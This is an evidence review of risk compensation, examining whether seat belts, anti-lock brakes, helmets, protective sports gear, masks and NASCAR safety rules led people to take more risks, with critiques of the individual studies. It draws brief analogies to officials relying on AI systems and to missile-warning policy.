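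Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019, by which time 21 more states had moved from secondary to primary enforcement. They also used a newer method that allows a law's effect to differ between states and change over time. Primary laws cut deaths in cars by 5 to 9%. In the main analysis, none of the laws had a detectable effect on deaths outside cars.

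Most of the exceptions appeared when Anderson and colleagues gave more weight to states with more people. In three of four versions of this weighted analysis, deaths outside cars rose in states that upgraded from secondary to primary enforcement. They say this is consistent with risk compensation. The table shows the weighted results for 1983 to 1997 beside Cohen and Einav's estimates of how much each type of law raised belt use. The percentages are approximate because they come from rounded figures.

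| Type of law | Rise in belt use | Deaths in cars | Deaths outside cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary enforcement | 11 points | −3% | +5% (not significant) |
| Primary enforcement from the start | 22 points | −7% | −2% (not significant) |
| Upgrade from secondary to primary | 13 points | −1% (not significant) | +14% |

If belts make drivers careless, the laws that raise belt use the most should harm pedestrians the most. But the largest rise in belt use came with no increase in deaths outside cars, while the upgrades came with a large increase in those deaths even though they raised belt use much less. Only five states and the District of Columbia upgraded in those years, and California has more people than the other five places combined, so the weighted result largely reflects California after 1993. Something else about California's roads seems at least as likely as belts to explain the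 increase.

### The missing lives

An offset might instead appear as fewer lives saved than expected. The federal road safety agency expected that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 5,536 lives a year, but Cohen and Einav estimated 1,500 to 3,000. If changed behaviour explained the whole gap, it would offset between 46% and 73% of the expected benefit.

Cohen and Einav blame the agency's calculation. The agency had assumed that deaths in cars would fall by 4.5% for every 10% rise in belt use, but it based that figure on belt use among drivers in fatal crashes, who are not typical of drivers on the road. Cohen and Einav estimated a fall of about 1.3%.

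*User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, by Leonard Evans (not the Evans of the 1991 study with Graham), raised a related problem, which he called selective recruitment. People who start wearing belts when a law arrives have a different risk of crashing from those who already wore them. Once Evans allowed for this, the fall in deaths after belt laws roughly matched what the belts should have achieved. He put the offset between 10% and minus 20%, where a negative offset means that drivers became more careful. He suggested that fastening a belt might remind people that they could crash.

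### The same driver with and without a belt

Drivers who choose to wear seat belts tend to be more careful already. Researchers who compare belted and unbelted drivers may therefore find that the belted ones drive more safely, even if the belt has made each of them a little bolder. Watching the same person drive with and without a belt avoids this problem. In ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless*, the psychologist Scott Geller argues that this is also the only direct test of risk compensation, since the theory is about how one person's behaviour changes.

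Geller's student Fredrick Streff ran such a test with go-karts for his dissertation, and the two later published it as *An Experimental Test of Risk Compensation*. Streff asked 56 students to drive around an oval clay track about 100 metres long, quickly but at a comfortable speed. Each drove 15 laps, took a break and drove 15 more. Streff randomly assigned them to wear a harness throughout, never wear one, put one on at the break or take it off at the break.

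In the first 15 laps, belted and unbelted students drove at about the same speed. Everyone got faster after the break, but those who had just put on the harness gained more speed than those who had worn it all along. Streff argues that people need a contrast before a belt makes them feel safer. In the first 15 laps, the belted students did not report feeling significantly safer than the unbelted ones, because neither group had anything to compare with. Students who took the harness off at the break felt less safe afterwards but did not slow down.

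The experiment supports risk compensation less strongly than its summary implies. The students who put the harness on at the break had been the slowest group in the first half, so they may have had more room to speed up. The fairest comparison is with students who drove unbelted in both halves, since both groups started unbelted, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. It is also unclear whether anyone became less safe. The students strayed from the centre of the track on the test corner only 28 times in 1,680 laps, and a fence surrounded the track. Two-thirds of them said they drove fast for fun. Evans also cites a test-track study in which drivers did not consistently change speed when they put a belt on or took it off.

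If Streff's idea about contrast is right, any extra recklessness should be greatest soon after a belt law starts, because many drivers begin wearing belts within months, and then fade as they forget what driving without one felt like. Anderson and colleagues estimated the effect of primary laws year by year. Deaths outside cars were slightly lower than expected in the first year and remained so after four years or more, though none of these differences was statistically significant. If new belt wearers did drive more boldly for a while, it was not enough to show up in these deaths.

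Judging by Hedlund's conditions, seat belts were unlikely to change drivers' behavior much. A small offset for belts is therefore compatible with a much larger one for a safeguard that people can feel helping them every day.

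## Did anti-lock brakes make drivers more dangerous?

Anti-lock brakes (ABS) are more likely than seat belts to lead to risk compensation, because they make it easier to drive fast or follow closely without crashing. A common mistake in emergencies is to brake so hard that the wheels lock, meaning they stop turning and the tyres slide. The driver can't steer if the front wheels lock, and the car may spin if the rear wheels lock. ABS detects when a wheel is about to lock, then releases and reapplies the brake on that wheel many times a second, so the driver can keep braking hard and still steer.

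Anti-lock brakes (ABS) work very well on the test track. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) describes tests of cars and LTVs (light trucks and vans) by NHTSA, the US road safety agency. No vehicle began to turn sideways in 494 straight-line emergency stops with ABS on, while some did on every surface with it off. ABS also shortened stopping distances by about 14% on ordinary wet roads, but only 5% on dry concrete. It lengthened them by 28% on gravel, because locked wheels pile up gravel in front of them, which helps slow the car.

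*Auto Safety and Human Adaptation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a track study in which drivers practised with ABS on wet surfaces and then chose to drive slightly faster. Their emergency stops were no shorter than with standard brakes, though they could still steer while braking. A small increase in speed can have this effect because stopping distance rises with the square of speed, so driving only 8% faster cancels a 14% cut in stopping distance.

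The practice may have mattered, because ABS does nothing until a wheel is about to lock, so many drivers seldom feel it working. Vrolix describes a Canadian experiment with 81 people in which those who had been through a demonstration of the extra control drove faster round a curve and accelerated harder than those who had not. Hedlund's first condition is that people must notice a safeguard, and ABS meets it less well than brakes that improve every stop. ABS should therefore affect people who drive all day more than people who drive to the shops.

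### Taxis in Munich and Oslo

Two of the best-known studies observed taxi drivers, who drive all day. In Munich, Aschenbrenner and Biehl tested risk homeostasis, which predicts that safety technology will not reduce accidents for long. They chose ABS because it had done well in tests but was still rare. According to the abstract of *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, they randomly assigned a sample of drivers to taxis of the same make that were identical except that only some had ABS. Random assignment prevented the more careful drivers from choosing ABS for themselves.

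From 1981 to 1983, taxis with ABS had a slightly higher accident rate than taxis without it, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Aschenbrenner and Biehl then studied how people drove in 1985 and 1986. Vrolix reports that drivers with ABS braked very hard more often, drove faster, took curves more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately. They also looked less far ahead and caused more situations in which someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision.

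Hard braking alone would be weak evidence of lost caution, since ABS makes it safer to brake hard. But ABS doesn't help a driver who takes a curve too fast without braking, so the sharper turns and poorer lane-keeping are hard to explain except as a loss of caution. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated. One was inattention because they felt safer. Another was overtrust, meaning that they overestimated how safe they were in certain conditions.

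Taken at face value, the accident rates imply an offset of about 100%. However, a German forecast had suggested that fitting ABS to every car would prevent only 10 to 15% of severe crashes. Chance variation in a single taxi fleet's accidents could have hidden a benefit of that size.

Counting accidents also ignores their severity. Leonard Evans, in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, points out that the two groups of taxis had different kinds of crashes. Those that ABS seemed to cause were less severe than those it seemed to prevent, so it may have reduced the total harm. But in a one-year follow-up at the same company, accident severity did not differ between the groups, and the taxis with ABS had more accidents on slippery roads, where ABS should have helped most.

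In Norway, Sagberg, Fosser and Sætermo (1997) filmed 213 taxis on the way to Oslo airport and surveyed the drivers on arrival. Taxis with ABS followed the vehicle ahead by 2.2 seconds on average, compared with 2.8 for taxis without it. At 80 kilometres an hour, the difference is about 13 metres. A car that slows by 6 metres per second every second on a wet road needs about 41 metres to stop from that speed. Shortening that distance by 14% saves about 6 metres. On these figures, drivers with ABS gave up about twice the distance they gained.

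The Oslo study also compared taxis with and without airbags, because Sagberg and his colleagues expected drivers to compensate more for equipment that helps avoid crashes than for equipment that protects them from injury. Their data on following distance supported this. They found no link between ABS and speed, but heavy traffic may have stopped drivers from going as fast as they liked. Unlike in Munich, the taxis were not assigned at random, so differences in the drivers' backgrounds might explain why those with ABS wore seat belts less often, as well as some of the difference in following distance.

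Both studies observed taxi drivers, who have an unusually good reason to hurry. NHTSA measured the speeds of ordinary passenger cars at several sites, in wet and dry conditions, and did not find a statistically significant increase in speed among cars with ABS. Those cars were slightly faster on average at every site, so there may have been a small effect. Even so, the average motorist probably compensates less than taxi drivers do.

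### What happened on the roads

The first crash statistics were disappointing. In January 1994 the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an American insurance research body, compared 1992 car models that had ABS with the 1991 versions that didn't, and found that ABS made little or no difference to the number or cost of collision claims. A Canadian analysis of insurance data found 9% fewer claims, but the average claim was 10% more severe, so the total damage was about the same. These results are weak evidence about dangerous crashes, because insurance claims include many low-speed bumps that ABS could not have prevented.

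Police and fatality records showed that ABS did have effects, but in opposite directions. The table compares NHTSA's first analysis of fatal crashes with Kahane and Dang's later one, both for passenger cars. The categories differ slightly between the two periods.

| Type of fatal crash | Change with ABS, 1989–93 | Change with ABS, 1995–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Car runs off the road | +28% | +9% |
| Collision with another vehicle on a wet road | −24% | −12% |
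| Collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | −27% | −13% |
| All fatal crashes | About zero | −1% (not significant) |

Researchers elsewhere found a similar pattern. A 1994 Swedish study was the first to show a shift from hitting other vehicles to running off the road. In Australia, Delaney and Newstead (2004) used police records from 1987 to 1998 and found that cars with ABS were less likely to collide with other vehicles but about 36% more likely to run off the road. The overall risk of a crash did not change.

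ABS did better in less serious crashes. From 1995 to 2007 it reduced all crashes involving cars by 6%, and crashes causing non-fatal injuries by about the same amount. The German forecast was a 10 to 15% reduction in crashes with injuries or heavy damage. If changed behaviour explained the whole gap, it would have offset 40 to 60% of the forecast benefit. But the forecast was for another country and used a different measure of severity, and drivers may have lost some of the benefit for reasons other than taking more risk.

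Evans estimated that on wet roads, cars with ABS were 32% less likely to run into the vehicle ahead but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. The most likely reason is that they stopped faster than the cars following them could. That would explain the extra rear impacts even if nobody drove less carefully. On dry roads, cars with ABS were 23% more likely to run into a moving vehicle ahead. This suggests closer following or higher speed, but the standard error was 15 percentage points, so the increase could be due to chance.

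### Why did more cars run off the road?

Faster driving would explain the extra run-off-road crashes, but so might drivers not knowing how to use the new brakes, among other things. The pedal vibrates when ABS is working, and some people may have lifted their foot in alarm. Others may have pumped the pedal, as they had learned to do with older brakes, which can keep ABS from working as intended.

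From 1995, NHTSA, carmakers and insurers ran campaigns telling drivers to keep pressing the brake pedal. The increase in fatal run-off-road crashes then fell from 28% to 9%, as one would expect if drivers were learning. Harless and Hoffer (2002), whose results Kahane and Dang summarise, found that the early increase was almost entirely among drivers who had been drinking. From 1993 to 1995, these drivers had 64% more fatal crashes than expected in cars with ABS, while sober drivers had 11% fewer. By 1996 to 1998, the increase among drinking drivers had disappeared. Harless and Hoffer suggested that these drivers had taken longer to learn.

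This is hard to reconcile with risk homeostasis, which predicts that people will offset more of a safety gain as they get used to it. It is easier to reconcile with risk compensation in general, because the campaigns also told drivers not to follow more closely or corner faster just because they had ABS, and some drivers may have been doing this and stopped. The benefits of ABS roughly halved between the two periods in the table, which could be because drivers were compensating more, but the two analyses used different comparison groups, so I wouldn't put much weight on that change.

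Another explanation is that ABS allowed people to steer off the road. When the front wheels lock, the car keeps going straight even if the driver swerves in panic. With ABS the swerve works, and the car may leave the road or start to slide sideways. Fatal crashes in which the side of a car hit a fixed object, such as a tree, rose by 30% overall and by 85% on wet, snowy or icy roads. This fits the steering explanation well, since the car in such crashes is usually already turning sideways. On a wet road, hard braking uses up much of the tyres' grip, so even moderate steering can start a slide. However, when NHTSA observed ordinary drivers in a simulator and on real roads, it found little evidence that they swerved off the road or that ABS made them drive more aggressively.

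Differences between the cars or their buyers seem less likely to explain the increase. Some models became more powerful or sportier when they gained ABS, and may have attracted bolder drivers. But on wet, snowy and icy roads, Kahane and Dang found more run-off-road crashes with ABS even among models that had it as standard and later dropped it. For differences in the cars or buyers to explain that, those models would have had to become tamer just as they lost ABS, which seems unlikely.

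Kahane and Dang concluded that they still had no convincing explanation. The pedestrian test that helped with seat belts can't settle the matter, because ABS also helps a driver to stop before hitting someone. The 13% fall in fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and animals shows that any extra risk-taking did not outweigh the better braking in those crashes, but drivers may still have been less careful than before. People have more reason to compensate for technology that helps them avoid crashes than for technology that protects them from injury, but that compensation is harder to detect in crash records, so studies that observe driving directly deserve more weight.

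### A safeguard that drivers did not use up

Electronic stability control, which builds on ABS, has been much more successful. It compares where the driver is steering with where the car is going, and corrects any difference by braking individual wheels or reducing engine power. NHTSA linked it to a 23% lower chance of a car being in a fatal crash. An earlier NHTSA analysis found that cars with stability control had 36% fewer fatal run-off-road crashes than cars with ABS alone. That reduction is much larger than the 9% increase in these crashes from ABS.

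Vaa (2013) notes an apparent paradox in how anti-lock brakes (ABS) and stability control affect crashes. The types of crash that increased with ABS are ones that faster driving could easily cause, yet stability control seems to reduce nearly every type. Both systems are designed to help drivers avoid crashes, so we can't tell from that alone whether a system will lead people to take more risk.

One possible reason is that drivers notice stability control less. It can correct a slide before the driver knows there is any danger, whereas ABS activates only when the driver brakes hard, and then it shakes the pedal. But the engineering may matter more. Stability control directly prevents the sideways slides that ABS did not address, and its benefit may be too large for a modest rise in speed to cancel. The crash figures do not distinguish between these two explanations.

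### Motorcycles

ABS has also worked much better on motorcycles than in cars. In research for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Eric Teoh compared motorcycles that had optional ABS with the same models without it. His first estimate, for 13 models from 2003 to 2008, was a 37% lower rate of fatal crashes, with a wide 95% range of 9% to 58% (Teoh, 2013, *Effects of antilock braking systems on motorcycle fatal crash rates*). With more data, the estimate fell to 31% (IIHS, 2013). The latest figure is 22%, from a study covering 65 models and the years 2003 to 2019 (Teoh, 2022, *Motorcycle antilock braking systems and fatal crash rates*).

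Insurance claims are consistent with this. HLDI's *Evaluation of motorcycle antilock braking systems, alone and in conjunction with combined* (2025) found 25% fewer collision claims and 29% fewer claims for riders' medical costs.

ABS probably affects motorcycles differently from cars mainly because a motorcycle needs its wheels to keep turning to stay upright. If the front wheel locks, a fall is almost inevitable. Many riders know this and brake too gently in an emergency. ABS lets them brake as hard as they need to, so their change in behaviour may add to the safety gain instead of offsetting it.

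Careful riders may be more likely to pay for ABS, which would make it look more effective than it is. Teoh checked this by comparing fatal crashes of motorcycles with and without ABS. IIHS's *Largest study of its kind strengthens argument for motorcycle ABS* (2021) reports that speeding, alcohol and helmet use were generally about equally common in both groups. If cautious buyers explained most of the benefit, speeding and drinking would probably have been less common among the riders with ABS, but the comparison can't rule out subtler differences in how people ride.

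ABS was linked to 32% fewer fatal crashes on standard and cruiser motorcycles, but only 12% fewer on supersports, which are built for speed. HLDI found an 11% reduction in supersport collision claims. IIHS suggests that people may ride these bikes faster and more aggressively. Supersport riders might be going faster because they have better brakes, as risk compensation predicts. They might equally have ridden just as fast without ABS, and have had more crashes that no brake could prevent.

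## Do helmets and protective gear make people bolder?

Bicycle helmets, like seat belts, protect against injury, but cyclists feel a helmet throughout the ride, so they may be more likely than belted drivers to respond to it. Helmets are also easier to study, because the same person can ride down the same hill with and without one on the same afternoon.

Cycling UK (2019), a campaign group, opposes helmet laws partly because of evidence that some people ride less cautiously in a helmet and that drivers leave helmeted cyclists less room. Its larger objection, which doesn't depend on risk compensation, is that these laws typically cut cycling by at least 30% and that the lost exercise shortens more lives than helmets could save.

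### Habitual and new wearers

Phillips, Fyhri and Sagberg (2011), in *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets*, asked 35 volunteers to ride 400 metres downhill, once with a helmet and once without. People who normally wore a helmet rode more slowly without it and said the ride felt riskier. People who didn't normally wear one rode at the same speed either way and felt no safer with the helmet on. In a follow-up, 13 cyclists slowed down when they had to ride with one hand, so speed seems to depend on how risky a ride feels.

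Phillips and his colleagues concluded that habitual wearers compensate for their helmets by riding faster, but their results could also mean that these cyclists slow down when they ride without one. Suppose two cyclists both ride down a hill at 25 kilometres an hour with a helmet and 22 without. The first rode at 22 before ever owning a helmet, and sped up after buying one. The second always rode at 25, but is now so used to the helmet that riding without it feels dangerous. Both would produce the same results in the experiment, but only the first has lost some of the helmet's safety benefit by riding faster.

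Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues (2019), in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*, make a similar objection and count the experiment as evidence against risk compensation. That seems too strong, because the habitual wearers did ride faster with a helmet than without, as the theory predicts, even if there is another explanation. But a helmet law mostly affects people who don't already wear helmets, and the new wearers in this experiment did not speed up.

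Cyclists who are new to helmets might speed up once they get used to them. *Still no risk compensation for bicycle helmets* (Sundfør, Fyhri and colleagues, 2016) describes how the same Norwegian group tested this in 2015 with people who did not usually wear a helmet. Each person rode 2.4 kilometres downhill with and without a helmet, spent one and a half to two hours getting used to the helmet on another route, and then repeated both rides. In the repeat rides, the 31 cyclists in the final analysis rode 0.32 kilometres an hour faster with the helmet than without. The 95% range ran from 0.9 slower to 1.5 faster, so the true effect could be zero or a modest increase. The researchers now thought helmets were unlikely to cause risk compensation.

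Two hours is a short time to form a habit, however, and none of these experiments followed new wearers for the months or years it may take to start relying on a helmet. Christopher Whyte's crisis simulations, in which officials used an unfamiliar AI system, have the same limitation. If leaders who have relied on a system for years behave like the habitual cyclists, they might become more cautious when it breaks down.

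One study, by Messiah and colleagues (2012), observed new wearers for longer and seemed to find that men sped up. The researchers recruited people in Bordeaux who were borrowing bicycles for at least four months, and gave some of them free helmets. Cameras at five sites in the city then recorded their speeds. Men averaged 19.2 kilometres an hour with a helmet and 16.8 without, though the gap appeared only at the slower sites. Women rode at about the same speed either way.

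The researchers randomly assigned the helmets, but the cyclists decided when to wear them. *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets* (Radun, Radun and colleagues, 2018) points out that a man might ride slowly to work without a helmet, to avoid sweating, and then wear one for a fast ride at the weekend. His speed would depend on the trip, not the helmet. The men who already rode fastest may also have been the ones who chose to wear the helmets. Nobody had measured their speed beforehand, and helmets appeared in only 99 of the 2,621 camera observations. Even so, 15 of the 20 publications that cited the study treated it as evidence of risk compensation, and two of the study's critics admit that they once did too.

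A German study supports the first of these explanations. For *Risk compensation?*, Schleinitz, Petzoldt and Gehlert (2018) fitted cameras and speed sensors to the bicycles of 76 people, who rode as they normally would for four weeks. Trips with a helmet averaged 4.5 kilometres, compared with 2.7 without. After adjusting for trip length, the rider's age and gender, and whether the bicycle was electric, the researchers found that helmets made no significant difference to speed. They suggest that people who expect to ride fast put on a helmet because they know that riding fast is riskier.

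### A helmet that protected nobody

In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) report a laboratory experiment in which nobody cycled. They told 80 people that they would wear an eye tracker while using a computer. The tracker was fake, and was attached to a bicycle helmet for 39 of them, chosen at random, and to a baseball cap for the other 41.

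Everyone then played a gambling game that researchers have also used to study people working with machines. Each press of a button inflated an on-screen balloon and earned imaginary money, which the player could bank at any time. The balloon could burst on any press from the 1st to the 128th, and if it did, the player lost the money from that balloon. Over 30 balloons, the helmet group averaged 40 presses on those that did not burst and the cap group averaged 31, a difference of 0.59 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a medium effect. The helmet group also scored 0.73 standard deviations higher on a questionnaire about the desire for thrills and new experiences.

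If the result is right, Hedlund's first condition needs revising, since Gamble and Walker never told participants that the helmet was safety equipment. It would also mean that a safeguard can make people bolder about dangers it doesn't reduce. Gamble and Walker suggest that wearing a helmet unconsciously makes people think of safety. They relate this to research on social priming, where several famous results have failed to replicate.

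Radun and Lajunen argue in *Bicycle helmets and the experimenter effect* that the experimenters may have caused the difference. The person who fitted the helmet or cap knew the purpose of the study and could have encouraged bolder play without meaning to. Gamble and Walker also did not report how they found their participants. If these were students who knew about Walker's earlier research on helmets, some may have guessed what he expected. Radun and Lajunen add that the questionnaire measures a personality trait, yet it showed a larger effect than the game did. It would be odd if a helmet changed someone's personality more than how they bet in the game. The two groups may also have differed to begin with, which the study could not rule out because nobody took the questionnaire or played the game before putting on the headgear.

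Taking more risk was also the better strategy in this game. If the balloon is equally likely to burst at any press, a player earns the most on average by planning to stop at 64 presses. Planning to stop at 40 would earn about 17% more than planning to stop at 31. So the helmet group may have been less timid rather than more reckless.

Schmidt, Kessler and colleagues came closest to a replication in *Wearing a bike helmet leads to less cognitive control* (2019). They recorded the brain activity of people playing a different risk game, and found that those in helmets had a weaker signal of a kind that the researchers associate with self-control. This offers some support, but a brain signal is not the same as a riskier choice, and nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of the balloon experiment with experimenters who did not know its purpose. Until someone does, the Norwegian rides are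 better evidence about cyclists.

### Drivers who overtake

A safeguard can also change how other people treat the person using it. The same psychologist, Ian Walker, fitted ultrasonic sensors to his bicycle and recorded about 2,300 vehicles overtaking him, with and without a helmet. On average, drivers left him less room when he wore the helmet. According to Scientific American's *Do Helmets Attract Cars to Cyclists?*, a truck and a bus also hit him during the study, both while he was wearing it. Two collisions are too few to prove anything.

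Olivier and Walter reanalysed Walker's data in *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing*. They split the vehicles into those that passed within a metre of him and those that did not, and found no association between helmet wearing and close passing. The helmet made a difference mainly among vehicles already more than two metres away, where a few centimetres hardly matter. In a 2019 reply, *Bicycle helmet wearing is associated with closer overtaking*, Walker and a co-author maintained that drivers did pass closer overall when he wore a helmet, by just over a fifth of a standard deviation.

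Both analyses can be right. Sorting the vehicles into two groups discards most of the information about distance, so it can easily miss a small shift. But a small shift in the average doesn't necessarily mean more dangerous passes. A larger problem is that Walker was the only cyclist and expected a particular result. Radun and Lajunen suggest, as pure speculation, that he might have turned his head more often without the helmet, which could have led drivers to expect a turn and give him more space.

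If drivers do pass closer to cyclists who wear helmets, that would offset some of the helmet's benefit, even though it isn't risk compensation by the cyclist. Similarly, rivals who know that a state has a safeguard could respond in ways that offset some of its benefit. A study that observes only the cyclist or only the state would miss these effects.

### Counting the studies

Esmaeilikia and colleagues searched five research databases in May 2017 for studies of bicycle helmets and risky behaviour. After screening 145 records, they included 23 studies: eight surveys, eight analyses of crash records and seven experiments. They counted 18 as evidence against risk compensation, three as mixed and two as support. The two supporting studies were Walker's overtaking study and the balloon experiment, both from the same laboratory.

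The count makes the case against compensation look stronger than it is. Only three of the 23 studies measured how the same person rode with and without a helmet, and all three came from the Norwegian group. In two of them, habitual wearers slowed down without a helmet, which the researchers themselves read as support for compensation. Many of the other studies could not have detected compensation. One found that schoolchildren who did not wear helmets were more likely to smoke, drink, skip school and bully others, which helps describe who wears a helmet but cannot show whether wearing one changes their behavior.

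Ten of the studies found that helmet wearers behaved more safely than other cyclists. In San Francisco, for example, 37% of the helmeted cyclists in collisions with motor vehicles were at fault, compared with 55% of those without helmets. As with seat belts, the wearers were probably more careful people to begin with. Some of the reviewers had published criticisms of Walker's work, although they applied the same inclusion criteria to every study.

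More recent evidence is still mixed. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a 2023 review of earlier meta-analyses, reports that adjusting for possible risk compensation barely changed one estimate of how well helmets work. It concludes that the fall in deaths and serious injuries probably outweighs any change in behaviour. But *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites a study in which cyclists who said they always wore a helmet got into risky situations more often than those who said they didn't, and another in which helmeted motorcyclists tended to speed, after allowing for how aware they were of the risks. These studies compare different people, so they have the same weakness as those that found helmet wearers to be safer.

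Some cyclists overtrust their helmets. *An Investigation into Helmet Use, Perceptions of Sports-Related Concussion* found that many competitive cyclists believed a helmet would protect them from concussion, though there is little evidence that it does. The survey measured beliefs but did not measure whether these cyclists raced any harder.

### Snow, rugby and ice hockey

Skiers took up helmets quickly and mostly by choice. According to *Are Risk-Taking and Ski Helmet Use Associated with an ACL Injury*, Shealy and colleagues found that helmet use rose from 8% to 84% between the winters of 1995–96 and 2011–12, while head injuries fell by 62%. Helmets would have had to prevent about three-quarters of wearers' head injuries to explain the whole decline, so other changes probably helped. Still, it seems unlikely that skiers offset most of the benefit by taking more risks.

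Studies of how people ski are less consistent. Shealy's group measured speeds with radar and found that skiers in helmets went faster, but the study did not measure why people chose a helmet, and fast skiers have more reason to wear one. Scott and colleagues (2007) interviewed skiers and snowboarders and found no sign that helmet wearers took more risks, but they relied on people to describe their own skiing honestly.

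Avalanche airbags seem more likely to make people bolder, because skiers buy them specifically for dangerous terrain. The airbag is a balloon packed in a rucksack. It inflates when the skier pulls a handle and helps keep them near the surface of the snow. In 2014 Haegeli and colleagues estimated that an inflated airbag cut the chance of dying in a serious avalanche from 22% to 11%. By the offset formula, skiers would have to get caught in twice as many such avalanches to cancel the benefit.

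Haegeli, Rupf and Karlen (2020) tested whether avalanche airbags might lead skiers to choose riskier terrain. In an online survey, skiers chose between hypothetical trips of varying danger, and their answers suggested that some would accept more danger with an airbag. But the survey measured only stated intentions. Someone at a computer may choose a steep slope they would avoid if they were standing above it, or may be too embarrassed to admit that an airbag makes them bolder.

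Players in contact sports can use extra protection to gain a competitive advantage, as racing drivers can with head restraints. In surveys, many young rugby players have said they play more confidently in padded headgear. McIntosh and colleagues (2009) ran a randomised trial with about 4,000 young players in Australia, assigning whole teams to standard headgear, thicker headgear or none and recording injuries over two seasons. Neither type of headgear reduced head injuries or concussions.

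This result could mean either that players offset all the protection by tackling harder or that thin foam does little to prevent concussion. The trial can't distinguish between the two because it measured injuries, not how people played. Many players also did not wear the headgear they received. The foam seems the more likely explanation, because harder tackling would have had to offset the padding's benefit almost exactly at both thicknesses.

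Ice hockey allows a test more like the pedestrian test for seat belts. A full face shield protects the face but not the neck, so if it encourages rougher play, neck injuries should rise. Benson and colleagues (1999) followed 642 Canadian university players for a season, about half of them in full shields and half in visors that cover only the upper face. Players in full shields had far fewer cuts and dental injuries, and no significant increase in neck injuries or concussions. The researchers did not assign the shields at random or measure how aggressively anyone played. A single season could also miss a moderate increase in serious neck injuries because they are rare, but the players clearly kept most of the protection for their faces.

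### The cost of wrongly expecting compensation

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization warned that masks could create a false sense of security and lead people to neglect hand washing. Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau (2020), in *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?*, found six randomised trials of masks in the community that had also measured hand hygiene. People in the mask groups did not wash their hands less in any of the trials, and in two they reported washing more. They therefore argued that the idea of risk compensation was a greater threat to public health than compensation itself, because it could delay useful protection. However, none of the trials measured how far apart people stood, which may matter more for a virus that spreads through the air. A later study found that people came closer when someone wore a mask, which suggests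 that some people do compensate, but it judged the compensation partial at best, which supports the case for not delaying masks.

Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau went further and called risk compensation a dead horse that needs burying. They cited reviews of helmets, vaccination and HIV prevention, and noted that randomised trials are less likely to find compensation than observational studies. For example, observational studies suggested that people who take drugs to prevent HIV have more unprotected sex, but a later review of randomised trials did not find this. One reason may be that some of these trials gave half the participants a placebo. If nobody knows who has the real drug, both groups should feel equally protected and change their behaviour equally, so comparing them can't reveal compensation. Randomised trials are usually the best evidence, but they can test this theory only if protected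 participants know they are protected.

The repeal of U.S. motorcycle helmet laws shows how much harm a wrong guess about risk compensation could do. By 1975 almost every state required all motorcyclists to wear helmets, because states without such a law could lose federal highway money. Congress removed that penalty in 1976, and within a few years about half the states had repealed or weakened their laws. Chenier and Leonard Evans estimated in 1987 that repeal increased motorcyclist deaths by about 25%.

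NHTSA has since estimated that a helmet cuts a rider's risk of dying in a crash by 37%. If repeal reduced helmet use from nearly everyone to about half, as happened in many states, deaths should have risen by about 29% with no change in how people rode. If riders had fully compensated by riding more carefully without helmets, deaths should not have risen at all. These figures come from different periods, so the small gap between 25% and 29% means little, but riders clearly did not make up for most of the lost protection. Some may have slowed down, as the Norwegian cyclists did.

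Risk compensation was not the main reason for repeal, since most opponents of helmet laws argued for personal freedom. Some would have wanted repeal even if they had known how many people would die. But anyone who supported it because they expected riders to compensate fully was badly wrong. A government could make the same mistake by rejecting a reliable missile-warning system because the system might embolden leaders. It would give up a real safety gain to avoid a change in behaviour that might have cancelled only a small part of that gain.

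## What happens when protected people compete?

A cyclist who speeds up in a helmet saves a minute or two and takes nothing from anyone else. A racing driver who takes an extra risk can gain a place, but only by taking it from another driver. Rival states are often more like the racing drivers, because one side tends to gain what the other gives up.

Racing is also easier to study than ordinary traffic. O'Roark's *Safety at the racetrack* gives several reasons, using the example of NASCAR, which runs the main American stock car series. Officials postpone races when it rains, nobody drives drunk, and the drivers are professionals who know the dangers. Race records list the accidents, and new safety rules start on known dates. The rules apply to everyone, so careful drivers can't select themselves into the protected group as careful cyclists do by wearing helmets. The economist Russell Sobel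 says in Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007) that he could in effect watch the same drivers, on the same tracks and in the same weather, as their cars became safer.

### Safer cars in NASCAR

Sobel and Nesbit's *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (2007) analysed NASCAR accidents from 1972 to 1993. It estimated that making the cars 10% safer led to about 2% more reckless driving, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). If this means that the chance of injury in each accident falls by 10% while the number of accidents rises by 2%, injuries fall by 8.2% instead of 10%, so the extra accidents offset 18% of the benefit. Accidents would have to rise by 11% to cancel all of it. Total injuries did fall, according to a passage from the study quoted in *Safer Cars and NASCAR*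 (2010).

Accidents could also have risen because different people were racing, for example if more part-timers entered. Sobel and Nesbit therefore looked separately at five drivers with long careers, including Richard Petty and Bobby Allison. These drivers also had more accidents as their cars became safer, but there were only five of them and they were getting older at the same time.

In 2001 NASCAR made a much larger change by requiring drivers to wear a head-and-neck restraint. When a car hits a wall, the belts stop the driver's body but the head keeps going, which can fracture the base of the skull. The restraint makes the head and body move together. ABC News' *Is NASCAR Racing Too Dangerous?* reported that it might have saved seven of the last ten NASCAR drivers killed, but that only a handful of drivers wore it in one race while it was optional. Some worried that it would slow their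 escape from a burning car. By late summer, however, nearly all drivers had chosen to wear it, so most already had the extra protection when the rule took effect in October.

In *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, Pope and Tollison (2010) used race-by-race data to study this rule as a natural experiment. Econlib quotes them as concluding that the restraint almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers but increased the number of accidents per race. They also concluded that it put spectators and pit crews (the mechanics who service cars during a race) in more danger. The restraint protects neither group, just as a seat belt doesn't protect pedestrians.

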